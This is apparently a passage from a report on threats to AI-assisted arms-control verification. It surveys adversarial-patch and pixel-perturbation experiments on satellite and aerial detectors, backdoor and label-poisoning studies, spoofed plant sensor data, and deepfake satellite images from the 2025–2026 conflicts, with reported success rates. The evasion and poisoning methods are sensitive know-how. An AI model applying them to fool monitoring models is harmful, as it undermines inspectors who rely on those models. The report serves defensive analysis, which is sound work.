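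In 2019 the panel reported that the *Yuk Tung*, a tanker under UN sanctions, had posed as another ship, the *Maika*, to take on fuel at sea in 2018. The real *Maika* was off West Africa at the time. Software can run a fairly simple check for one identity that appears in two distant places at once, but the check fails if the real ship is not transmitting or the false identity is invented.

These cases involve sanctions evasion, not deception of a treaty inspectorate's model, and the public evidence does not show whether the crews had automated screening in mind. The cases do show that governments' adversaries falsify the kinds of records that procurement models use. Outside scrutiny has since changed, because Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024 and 11 governments later set up a replacement team outside the UN.

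### Checking ships by radar

Satellite radar records ships' positions independently of their crews. A metal hull reflects radar pulses strongly, so a ship appears as a bright spot on the sea. Software can detect these spots and compare them with the AIS positions broadcast at the same moment. A spot with no matching broadcast may be a ship that has switched off its transponder. If the radar shows nothing at a broadcast position, that position may be false.

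Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) applied this method worldwide in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, published in *Nature*. They used deep learning to find and classify vessels in satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021, then matched them with AIS data. They estimated that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems, as was 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessel activity.

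A vessel can be missing from public tracking without breaking the law. Many countries do not require fishing boats to use AIS, and some track them through government systems that are not public. A missing signal, like a chemical discrepancy, is therefore weak evidence of deception unless the ship was required to transmit. It is stronger evidence for a large tanker, which normally has to broadcast, than for a fishing boat.

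The radar satellites in the study mostly observe coastal waters and return to the same place only every several days, so they can miss a short meeting between two ships on the open ocean. Small boats and wooden boats reflect less of the radar signal and are harder to detect. Comparing radar and broadcast positions does not expose a ship that broadcasts its true position under a false name, because the positions match. Measuring the ship's length may reveal the false identity if the ship differs enough in size from the one it claims to be. Radar also cannot show a ship's cargo. Egypt discovered what the *Jie Shun* was carrying by searching it.

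## Experiments on misleading image-recognition models

In an evasion experiment, researchers try to make the model itself err, whereas a false customs entry can mislead a model that is working correctly. In some experiments where researchers could edit the image file, every attempt succeeded. When researchers instead printed a pattern, placed it outdoors and photographed it from above, the effect ranged from large to none.

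### Why a small change can flip the answer

An image classifier turns the brightness of thousands of pixels into a score. The simplest kind multiplies the brightness x of each pixel by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The answer is "cooling tower" if the score is above zero and "no cooling tower" otherwise. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either +1 or −1, and the score is 50. Someone changes each pixel by 0.01, which is too little to see. If the changes are in random directions, they mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 1. But if every change lowers the score, it falls by 100, to −50, and the answer becomes "no cooling tower".

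A model can therefore cope well with camera noise and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size. Deep networks are more complicated than a single sum, but they often behave much like one when the changes are small. This explanation is only partial, and *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) noted that a complete theoretical understanding was still missing.

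In this example, the attacker needs to know something about the weights, and the change has to reach the model intact, which is hard to achieve outdoors. When a camera photographs a printed pattern from far away, fine details blend into a single pixel and the light shifts the colours, so the small contributions no longer add up. Most physical tests therefore use a patch, a bold pattern that covers a small part of the scene, instead of an invisible change. People can see the patch but may not guess what it is for.

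### Altering the image file

Sandia National Laboratories, which supplied the IAEA with a video review algorithm, has also tested how easily someone could mislead models that analyse safeguards images. *Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022), a presentation on AI for IAEA safeguards, gives examples involving the tall, curved cooling towers found at many power plants. After a nearly imperceptible change to the image, a model labelled a cooling tower as something else. It also labelled another image as a cooling tower, though the image showed none. The researchers changed only the images, not the model. These single examples show that a model can be misled this way, but not how often it would be.

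Farley and Katinas (2023), in a report also called *Deep Deception*, used images of cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The cylinders lay at various angles among distracting objects. A highly accurate model misclassified every image the researchers altered, although people could not see the changes. The researchers also misled a model on images with more than one target object. They then demonstrated a countermeasure that can sometimes detect such changes by breaking an image down into coarse and fine patterns and looking for traces of the alteration.

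Both Sandia tests used a standard research method that, in its usual form, requires full knowledge of the model and the ability to change any pixel after the camera has taken the picture. An inspected state would normally have neither advantage, and if the camera authenticates its pictures, an altered file fails the check. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder who had broken into the inspectorate's computers could do far more damaging things than adjust pixels. They consider pixel changes a more realistic threat when one service collects the images and sends them to another for analysis, as happens when an inspectorate buys commercial satellite pictures. The Sandia results mean that the model offers little protection if the security around it fails.

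In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how much it helps to keep a model secret. Their model correctly classified 73 per cent of the unaltered pictures in a standard collection of small photographs. They then attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew about it.

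| What the attacker knew | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything about the model | 8% |
| Its training data and design, but not its final settings | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy thus preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. When the attacker's own training pictures were blurred to imitate a different sensor, the model got 20 per cent right. Zhang and colleagues warn that the figures may differ for other models. The test suggests that an inspectorate should not rely on secrecy alone, but because the attacker could still edit the picture files directly, it provides little evidence about patterns that have to work through a camera.

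### One pattern for many views

Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, and the season, light and angle change between visits. Czaja and colleagues examined whether a single pattern could mislead a model on a whole series of such images. They believed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples in visible-light satellite images.

The researchers tested a model that sorts satellite pictures into 63 types of site, such as "hospital" or "crop field". They had complete knowledge of the model and chose 66 places, each with at least eight usable images. In the middle of each image, they digitally inserted an opaque square, scaled to a fixed size in metres, rather than building anything on the ground. They then counted how often the model misclassified images it had previously classified correctly.

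A square 50 metres wide, designed from only the first image of each place, caused errors on 51 per cent of the images. When the researchers designed it from the first four images, the rate rose to 67 per cent. For a 30-metre square, the rates were 38 and 52 per cent. Making the model give one particular wrong answer was harder. The 50-metre square achieved this on 19 per cent of the images when designed from one image of each place and on 53 per cent when designed from four.

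The pattern could also fail on an image that looked almost the same as one it had worked on. For example, the model mistook a helicopter landing pad for an office building in one picture but recognised it in a very similar one.

If the model misclassifies 67 per cent of images and the errors are independent, it will misclassify eight images in a row only about 4 per cent of the time (0.67⁸). The real figure is probably higher, because the same pattern on the same site will tend to succeed or fail repeatedly. Still, a state that wants to hide a plant for years has to deceive the model on nearly every clear image, because the inspectorate may need only one correct classification.

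The conditions favoured the attack because the researchers excluded images with heavy cloud, a low sun or a steep viewing angle. They did not compare their patterns with a plain square of the same size, so some of the errors may have occurred simply because the patterns covered the middle of the site.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured how much less effective a pattern is when it has to work in many images. The researchers placed patterns on the roofs of vehicles in a simulated city, as a drone would see them. In one test, they used 24 images and a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. Patterns tailored to a single image made the model fail on all 24. A single pattern meant to work on every vehicle succeeded on 58 per cent, and on 42 per cent when restricted to what a printer can reproduce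 and a camera can resolve. In the main test, which used a wider range of heights and angles, the printable version succeeded in 13 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the run.

Shrestha and colleagues tried the printable pattern on 11 models and subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size. For each of the four object detectors, which draw boxes around the vehicles they find, the failure rate rose by no more than 2.6 percentage points. For one of the models that mark pixels, it rose by about 60 points, although the researchers had not used that model to design the pattern. On a large box truck, almost any object on the roof, even a grey square, helped one model find more of the vehicle. An inspectorate therefore cannot infer how vulnerable its own model is from someone else's experiment.

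Patterns also become less effective when they are designed to be more practical. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) tested camouflage on vehicles in computer-generated aerial images. Unrestricted textures were highly effective, but textures that would be easier to apply to a real vehicle were less so.

### Printed patterns photographed from above

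Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran one of the first outdoor tests using footage taken from above. They put printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They compared the detector's average confidence in detecting each car with and without the pattern.

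The detector's confidence fell by between 25 and 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. Whether a detector still reports the car depends on its threshold. In one example, a car's score fell from 0.91 to 0.29, so a detector that reports everything above 0.5 would have missed it. If the score had fallen by only 25 per cent, to 0.68, the same detector would still have reported the car.

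The researchers knew everything about the detector and had designed the patterns using hundreds of pictures of the same street and car park. In digital tests, random patterns also reduced the detector's confidence, by 29 per cent on the street and 51 per cent in the car park, compared with 71 and 88 per cent for the designed patterns. The outdoor test had no cars with random patterns, so part of its effect may have come simply from covering the roof. Still, this is the best evidence that a printed pattern can mislead a detector in images taken from above.

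*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares digital and outdoor tests of patterns meant to mislead a vehicle detector. Only the digital results are new. The outdoor figures are repeated from the 2021 study by Du and colleagues, whom Woo and Lee credit in their table. In the digital tests, a pattern around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, and one on the roof reduced it by 73 per cent. Outdoors, roof patterns were more effective, reducing confidence by 66 to 80 per cent on the street, while surrounding patterns reduced it by only 25 and 57 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that a surrounding pattern needs exact placement, while a roof pattern moves with the car.

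The desert trial by Hartnett and colleagues produced a very different result. They drove a Jeep around a property in California's Mojave Desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patterns about 1.2 metres wide to the vehicle and laid others along its route. Bright sunlight, dust and trees made it harder for the detectors to recognise the vehicle and for the patterns to mislead them.

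The patterns had worked well digitally, cutting one detector's accuracy score from 0.45 to zero and another's from 0.71 to 0.02. The second detector still found almost as many of the real vehicles as before, but its score fell because the pattern caused many false detections. These would waste an analyst's time without hiding anything.

The researchers found no outdoor frame in which the patterns worked as intended. To check for a printing mistake, they photographed the patterns close up with a phone, and the false detections returned. A pattern they inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The patterns had therefore failed somewhere between the paper and the drone's camera.

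Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main reason was scale. They had designed some of the patterns on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. A pattern 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres across at that scale, about 40 times as wide as the printed sheet. The sheet would be only about four pixels wide in such an image. In a digital example, shrinking the pattern to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to remove the effect.

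Zhang and colleagues describe the trial slightly differently. They report that at about 100 feet (30 metres), the patterns made the detectors mark the Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared at greater heights. The two accounts are compatible because the patterns were not designed to make one vehicle register as two.

The trial is weaker evidence against the threat than its result suggests. Hartnett and colleagues tried only one type of attack and put modest resources into it. They had not designed the patterns for this landscape, and they designed only one to handle changes of scale. They also did not use the best detectors available. The researchers doubt that much greater resources would have produced patterns that work in a wide range of conditions, but they call this a conjecture. Du and colleagues did get an effect from 60 metres, at a site they had photographed beforehand.

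Shrestha and colleagues also tested printed patterns on die-cast model vehicles, photographed from a proportionally shorter distance. All 21 attempts failed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), which is above the 12.1 per cent that their simulation predicted. If the simulation were right, 21 attempts would all fail about 7 per cent of the time, so the test could not show that the patterns work less well in reality than in the simulation.

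Distance also reduces the effect at ground level. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed a printed pattern with a phone. The detector's accuracy score rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased from zero to nine metres. The pattern was also less effective in stronger light.

### Patterns that are easy to spot

Camouflage designed to fool image-recognition models is of little use if software can detect the pattern itself. Van Etten tested whether it could in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a blog post from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. He digitally placed ten published patterns on satellite images, varying their size and position, and trained a detector to recognise them. On 1,029 new images, the detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that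 counts both misses and false alarms.

The detector earned that score on the same ten patterns it had learned from, so the score doesn't show whether it could find others. A state would be unlikely to choose a pattern from a published paper. Van Etten left open whether somebody could design patterns that are hard to spot, and how much variety that would take.

*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) supports the general point with a larger test of 24 patterns meant to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans. On average, the patterns were 24 per cent easier to detect than the vehicles they were supposed to hide. Some patterns may be less conspicuous than others, but the 2024 study of vehicle camouflage suggests that restricting a pattern's appearance tends to make it less effective.

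In arms control, an odd pattern on a roof would also be an anomaly that inspectors could ask the state to explain, even if the model had failed to recognise the building underneath. But this works only if someone looks for such patterns. A model trained to find reactors will not report a strange roof unless its developers add a second check.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with radar images. In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32 per cent. But the reflectors appear as bright spots that draw attention to their location, and retraining the detector raised its score back to 56 per cent. The RAND researchers conclude that ordinary camouflage and concealment are often cheaper and more effective than methods designed specifically to fool a model.

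### Whether the threat is growing or overstated

Analysts increasingly want to use AI on satellite images for arms control because it saves time. In *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, presented at a CTBTO conference, Jingjie He (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences sees a growing risk that this will make the analysis less accurate and less secure. She considers four threats, which include both digital and physical attacks: data poisoning, evasion, attempts to find out what data a model learned from, and attempts to copy the model. She proposes a six-part defence framework against them.

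Jingjie He returned to the subject in *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article cites the satellite study by Czaja and colleagues, the outdoor test by Du and colleagues and some experiments with backdoors, but not the desert trial, the RAND report or Van Etten's work, which are the main evidence that physical attacks are difficult.

Hartnett and colleagues write that the real-world threat "may be overstated", and the RAND report reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to hide objects from the US military. Part of their disagreement with Jingjie He is about scope. RAND studied only physical ways an enemy might hide objects from sensors, while He also includes digital attacks on images and corrupted training data. The failure of a physical pattern in the desert doesn't show whether tampering with image files or training examples would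 work. The two sides still disagree about physical evasion, and the conditions of the experiments explain much of that difference.

| Experiment | Knowledge of the model | Where the pattern had to work | Camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farley and Katinas | Full, for the usual form of the method | In the altered image itself | None; edited files | Every altered image misread |
| Czaja and colleagues | Full | At a site already seen once or four times | None; edited satellite images | 38 to 67% misread |
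| Du and colleagues | Full | At a site photographed in advance | Building or drone, 40 to 60 m up | Confidence down 25 to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Full for some detectors, limited for others | In an unfamiliar landscape | Drone, mostly about 120 m up | No intended effect |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Full for two of 11 models | On model vehicles, after design in a simulated city | Close to scale models | No effect found |

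The attacks worked best when the researchers knew both the model and the scene. An inspected state knows its own sites very well, so its knowledge of the scene is closer to that of Du and colleagues than to that of Hartnett and colleagues. It is much less likely to know the inspectorate's model. RAND's test on small photographs suggests that an attacker who can edit image files may succeed without knowing the model, but none of these studies showed that a printed pattern can reliably mislead an unknown model in images taken from above.

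Distance helps inspectors because a pattern must be larger to mislead a model when each pixel covers more ground. Satellites a few hundred kilometres away record far less detail than a drone, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work from such distances. They conclude that this rules out vehicles and leaves only targets that stay more or less in one place. Weapons plants stay in one place, so RAND's argument is weaker for treaty verification than for a battlefield, but analysts would have years to notice a pattern that large.

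Weather has received much less testing. Du and colleagues filmed in sun and shade but not in rain, snow or fog. When they added simulated weather to their digital images, the patterns became about ten percentage points less effective. Patterns designed in advance for bad weather did worse than the others, even in the images with simulated weather. A real site goes through all the seasons, and a pattern painted on a roof would also fade and get dirty.

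Repeated viewing makes deception harder, but how much harder depends on the sensor. RAND calculates that if a pattern works on 99 per cent of video frames, a detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second and independent errors. An inspectorate may have only a few satellite images of a site each year, and a model might get all of them wrong. But those images are taken weeks or months apart, so they differ more than successive video frames do.

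The danger to an inspectorate therefore depends on the kind of attack it expects. Even a detection rate of 40 per cent would make a clean result nearly worthless. The strongest test by Czaja and colleagues left only 33 per cent of images correctly classified, and Sandia's uranium cylinder test left none, but the desert trial produced no comparable effect. An inspectorate that protects its image files and keeps its models secret has good reason to worry less about printed patterns than about ordinary concealment, such as the false roof over Syria's reactor.

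That judgement rests on tests with vehicles. None of these studies put a physical pattern on a building, photographed a physical pattern from a satellite, or used an inspectorate's own model. Many of the detectors were old designs. The desert trial used one from 2015, well before the general-purpose models that researchers have begun to try on safeguards images. The trials also did not include the analyst who reviews what the model flags. RAND left decoys for later work, but the false detections in the desert footage suggest that a pattern may be better at wasting analysts' time than at hiding a target.

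## Experiments on corrupted training data and falsified records

A state that corrupts a model's training data weakens the model itself, so a single success could affect every site the inspectorate later checks. If the state instead deceives a finished model, it has to do so again for every new image. In one experiment, a few dozen false labels made a model fail on a whole category, but the test closest to a state's real position found only a weak effect. A state can also feed false data to a sound model after training. Much of the evidence on this comes from real cases in which governments, companies and propagandists altered satellite images.

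### Why training data are a particular worry

Inspectorates have few relevant examples to train a model on, so each example strongly influences it. To corrupt one per cent of a training set, an intruder would have to alter 10,000 images in a set of a million, but only two in the set of 202 pictures of nuclear power plants that researchers collected in 2024. Experts can, however, examine 202 images one by one, which would be impractical with a million.

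What a state could corrupt depends on where an example comes from and who labels it.

| Training material | Who could falsify it | Who labels it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage from declared plants | The operator, by staging what the camera sees | Inspectors |
| Readings from the operator's instruments | The operator | Inspectors, who may rely on the operator's declarations |
| Purchased satellite images | The state, by changing the site, or the supplier | Analysts |
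| Public data sets and ready-made models | Whoever publishes or hosts them | Their publishers |

Inspectors label the pictures for Euratom's camera tool, so an operator might stage a scene but could not choose its label. An anomaly detector is more vulnerable because it learns from a period assumed to be normal. If a diversion occurred during that period, the model may classify the next one as normal too. Ready-made components, such as the public data sets behind the IAEA's building detector and the large network inside Euratom's tool, may also bring in data that nobody at the inspectorate has examined.

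Rival states may want to share one model so that both accept its results. Each then has to trust that the other has not planted a backdoor, which ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal. Suppose the trigger for a backdoor appears by chance in one image in a million. Testers who try 10,000 ordinary images have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, so the model will almost certainly pass.

Both sides could examine the model and its training data, but this might expose secrets. Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, trained separate building detectors on images of Rio de Janeiro, Shanghai and Las Vegas. With full access to a model, they could tell which city's images it was trained on, because it made the smallest errors on that city. When they trained the models on outlines of the scenes instead of full pictures, the method failed in two of the three cases.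 The three cities look very different, so the result does not show that this method could identify a particular plant. But an inspectorate that promises to keep a state's images confidential would have to consider the risk before handing over a model trained on them.

### Backdoors in satellite-image models

According to the survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), Brewer, Lin and Runfola were the first to study backdoors in models that classify satellite images. They used one data set on land use and another on road quality. They put altered examples into the training data themselves, then tested whether the backdoor's trigger changed the model's answers.

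The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending heavily on which categories the researchers chose and on features common in satellite images. They also tried two existing defences designed to detect unusual activity inside the network, and found them generally ineffective.

Because success rates vary so widely across categories, a state that cannot experiment on the inspectorate's model would not know whether its backdoor would work every time or never. But a low average success rate gives the inspectorate little reassurance, because the category it cares about may be one where the backdoor succeeds most often.

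The researchers could change both the training set and the later test images, which is far more control than an inspected state would normally have. The marks in their images were also easy to see, as *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* points out, and that paper presents a less conspicuous method. A treaty body that builds a small training set and has its own experts label it would have a fair chance of noticing marks as visible as the researchers' were. It would have much less chance if it downloaded a large public data set or bought a finished model.

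Lanier and colleagues gave the attacker less control. In their scenario, the attacker wants to hide buildings from a model that classifies images by whether they contain any. The attacker can place a pattern on the buildings to be hidden and in some of the scenes that later become training images, but cannot edit the image files pixel by pixel and does not know the model's exact design. The researchers simulated this by digitally adding the patterns to satellite images of Shanghai. They tried two types of pattern and altered between 1 and 30 per cent of the training images.

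The model's normal accuracy was 93 per cent. The table gives its accuracy on images with the pattern, as a percentage of that normal level.

| Share of training images altered | First type of pattern | Second type of pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101% | 89% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% |
| 15% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | 96% |

In the best case for the attacker, accuracy fell from 93 to about 83 per cent. All other results were within four per cent of normal, and in one case the model did slightly better than before. Lanier and colleagues call the attack very weak.

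Even the one larger drop is doubtful evidence. It appeared when 1 per cent of the training images (about 37 of 3,650) carried the pattern, and almost vanished at 10 per cent. Poisoning more images should strengthen a backdoor if it has any effect, so the drop may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

Lanier and colleagues suggest several reasons why the poisoning failed. Their model was good but far from perfect, and earlier work indicates that poisoning is more effective against very accurate models. Small variations in how the pattern looked from image to image may also have kept the model from learning it. If so, real conditions would help the inspectorate, because light, weather and viewing angle vary between satellite passes. Finally, the model may have learned to ignore the pattern and relied on the buildings instead.

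This study reflects a treaty body's situation better than the one by Brewer and colleagues, because an inspected state controls its own sites and usually little else. However, it is a single experiment on one city, with a model that performed only one task. Its negative result shows that a physical backdoor is not easy to produce, but a government could spend far more on the attempt than a university team did.

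An experiment on sound recordings suggests that control over the labels makes a big difference. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a model sorted about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at urban intersections into six classes. Labelling some of the trucks in the training data as "car" was enough to make the model fail on trucks, although this corrupted fewer than 0.5 per cent of the labels, or at most about 48 recordings.

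Developers can miss a failure like this because they often look at overall accuracy. If trucks make up 3 per cent of the test recordings and the model misclassifies all of them, its overall accuracy falls by no more than three percentage points. In verification, the rare category is usually the one that matters, so inspectorates need to check each category separately, using test examples that were not handled by the same people as the training data.

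The result applies to satellite images only in a general way, since vehicle noise is a different kind of signal. It also depends on access to the list of labels. An inspected state lacks that access when inspectors label the data and store the labels on their own computers, unless it breaks in or recruits an insider. An inspectorate loses part of that protection if it hires a contractor to label its images or relies on the operator's account of what happened on a given day.

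### False readings from nuclear plants

Nuclear plant operators record a great deal of data to control their processes, keep the plant safe and account for nuclear material. Inspectors have long been interested in these records but still make limited use of them, partly because they cannot easily confirm that an operator's instruments are reliable and that nobody has tampered with the readings.

In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory looked for a way to use instrument records without trusting all of them. They first developed an algorithm that recognises the traces of particular operations in example data from a nuclear facility. They then assumed that some of the instruments were authenticated and the operator could falsify the rest, and used machine learning to assess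 how difficult it would be to conceal the operations without the false readings being detected.

The method works because instruments in the same plant measure related quantities. Suppose an operator pumps 200 litres out of a tank and wants to hide it. The inspectorate has authenticated the tank's level gauge, but the operator controls the flow meter on the outlet pipe. A flow reading of zero would contradict the gauge, and a reading of 200 litres would reveal the transfer. Without the authenticated gauge, the operator could make all the readings agree, and comparing them would not reveal the transfer.

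Measurement error limits what such comparisons can find. If the gauge is accurate only to within five litres, it cannot detect the loss of three. The choice of instruments also matters, since an authenticated thermometer in the control room would hardly constrain what the operator reports about the tank. A study like this could help an inspectorate decide which instruments to authenticate when it cannot afford to authenticate them all.

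This experiment is the closest of these to real safeguards work, and Grimes and colleagues also discuss what the IAEA would have to resolve before using the approach. Even if a machine learning system fails to find a false record that fits the authenticated readings, a cleverer opponent may find one, so the measured difficulty is at best an estimate. The inspectorate also has to learn what normal readings look like, probably from the operator's own history. If the operator has falsified the data from the start, the model will learn the false relationship as normal.

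### Landscapes that do not exist

Satellite images lack this kind of built-in cross-check, because a single picture can be consistent in every detail and still be false. In *Deep fake geography* (2021), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied how AI could produce such pictures. According to Binghamton University, they combined satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, with images of Seattle and Beijing, then looked for differences between the false pictures and true ones. They also proposed and evaluated a detection method. Zhao explained in the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) that the aim was to learn how to detect fakes, not to prove that people can make them.

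The study's 4,032 genuine and 4,032 false images are now of limited use for testing detectors. In *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory researchers Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) consider them outdated because image generators have improved so much. They also found that many fakes in existing collections have obvious flaws, such as blurring, warped features and website logos. A detector that learns to spot these flaws can score well on such images but miss a careful forgery.

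Arndt and colleagues built a small test set with better fakes, containing 30 genuine images and 30 altered ones. They pasted a random piece of another picture into ten of the altered images, placed a chosen object such as a building or a runway in a plausible spot in another ten, and used an image generator to fill in part of the scene in the last ten. They recorded which pixels they had changed, so testers can check both whether a detector raises an alarm and whether it finds the altered area. This test is more realistic for a treaty body, because a state that wanted to hide one building would have no reason to invent the whole landscape.

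Sixty images are too few to establish that a detector is reliable. Even a detector that caught all 30 fakes could miss up to about 10 per cent of similar ones, and up to about 26 per cent of any one of the three types (both at 95 per cent confidence).

*Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of detectors. Zaveri and Maiya, of the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia, tested 20 models on genuine images and three kinds of manipulation: content from image generators, slight changes to many pixels, and patches like those in the evasion experiments. The models included general-purpose ones, ones trained on satellite images, and ones that handled both images and text.

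When the test images resembled the training images, the models were fairly good at recognising generated content and patches. They most often confused genuine images with those that had slight pixel changes. They also did worse on images from other sources and on variants of a manipulation that were not in the training data. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a detector that does well on a benchmark may not be reliable in practice.

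A treaty body would probably face these harder conditions, because it buys images from several companies, whose satellites differ, and a state has no reason to use a manipulation from a published benchmark. If the IAEA ran a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on the roughly 2,800 images it acquired in 2025, it would also get about 140 false warnings in a year, and perhaps no correct ones. Analysts could check them all, but they might soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

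The inspectorate does have one advantage over the models in this study, which is that it can buy another picture of the same place.

### Fakes from the conflicts of 2025 and 2026

Investigators also compared images to expose most of the fake satellite pictures that circulated in recent wars. NDTV's *Little to show post Operation Sindoor, Pakistan tries hard again* lists seven claims of damage to Indian air bases and airports after the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The imagery analyst Damien Symon checked them against other satellite images. NDTV is an Indian outlet with a clearly partisan tone, and the images alone do not prove its claim that the Pakistani state ran the whole campaign. But Symon published his comparisons, and Strick's *Satellite Imagery, manipulation and account transparency* (2026) also reports that analysts quickly exposed doctored images from the conflict.

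At most three of the seven claims relied on altered images. Someone had added dark spots to pictures of Adampur air base and Jammu airport, and a picture of Srinagar airport was either altered or misread. The other four claims gave false explanations for real features in unaltered images, so a manipulation detector would not have caught them. The fighter supposedly destroyed at Adampur was a different aircraft, photographed during maintenance two months before the fighting, next to soot from engine tests. Oil stains at Bhuj, a cloud's shadow at Naliya and old ground marks at Adampur were also presented as evidence of strikes.

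More fakes appeared during the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. DW's *Fact check* (2026) and Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an AFP report, describe several, as well as one from Niger.

| What the image claimed to show | What was false | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A destroyed American radar in Qatar, published by the Tehran Times | AI had altered an older picture of a US base in Bahrain | A Google Earth image from February 2025 with vehicles in identical positions |
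| Explosions at the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar | Someone had copied the same smoke plume several times onto a real image | The plumes were all at nearly the same stage |
| An airstrike on an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground in Iran | The image was AI-generated | Meaningless coordinates and an invisible watermark from Google's AI |
| The terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire | The images were almost certainly AI-generated | The satellite company Vantor's own images |

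The refinery image came from an account impersonating MizarVision, a real Chinese company that analyses satellite images. MizarVision had already warned that any accounts in its name on X were impostors. This trick poses little risk to an inspectorate that orders images directly from a supplier, but the inspectorate could still receive such an image from a third party.

The Bahrain case shows that a claim can be true even when an image offered as evidence for it is fake. Iran had attacked the base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. Likewise, a secret plant could exist even if someone submitted a forged image of it to an inspectorate. But a state under suspicion could use the forgery to discredit genuine evidence.

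Making a fake satellite image now takes very little skill. On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users create an image of a chosen place by typing what they wanted to see there. Matt Korda's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) shows two Russian missile silos, one real and one he made with the tool. Google pointed out that the tool put an invisible watermark on every image, but researchers quickly disputed that this was enough for people to identify the fakes. Google temporarily withdrew the tool the next day.

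Watermarks helped expose some of the wartime fakes because the forgers had used a commercial product and left the marks in place. A government could avoid such products, so a missing watermark is not evidence that an image is genuine.

Comparison requires other images, which became harder to get during the Iran war. The Decoder reports that Planet Labs, a large American satellite company, extended its delay in releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks. A fake can spread publicly long before anyone outside government can check it. The delay is less serious for a treaty body, which rarely has to reach a conclusion within two weeks, and a hidden plant will usually still be there when the images are released.

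These cases were hurried propaganda, so they are a poor measure of what a state could do with more time and a specific inspectorate to deceive. Investigators exposed them because they were public and often crude. A careful forgery seen by only a few analysts would attract much less scrutiny.

### When the supplier alters the image

An incident from 2013 is more relevant to a body that buys its images than any of the wartime fakes. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear weapons for the Federation of American Scientists, wanted a picture of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands, where the United States stores nuclear bombs. Google Earth showed only a blur, so he bought a high-resolution image from the company AeroGRID. The image seemed to show the whole base (Kristensen, 2013, *Nukes in Europe*).

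Someone had erased a weapons storage area from an image Kristensen bought and filled the space with trees, fields and invented forest roads. The invented roads joined real ones that would otherwise have come to a suspicious dead end. The seller had not told Kristensen about the alteration, but he noticed it when he examined the image more closely. He then found an image on Microsoft's Bing Maps that still showed the storage area and compared the two to see how much had been changed.

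According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*, an old Dutch law required Dutch companies to obscure military and royal sites in their images. Nobody was trying to mislead an inspectorate, and no machine learning was involved, but the case shows that a legitimate company can sell a customer a false image that shows a convincing landscape and carries no warning. Authenticating the file on delivery would not have helped, because it really did come from the supplier; the data would have to be authenticated from the camera onward.

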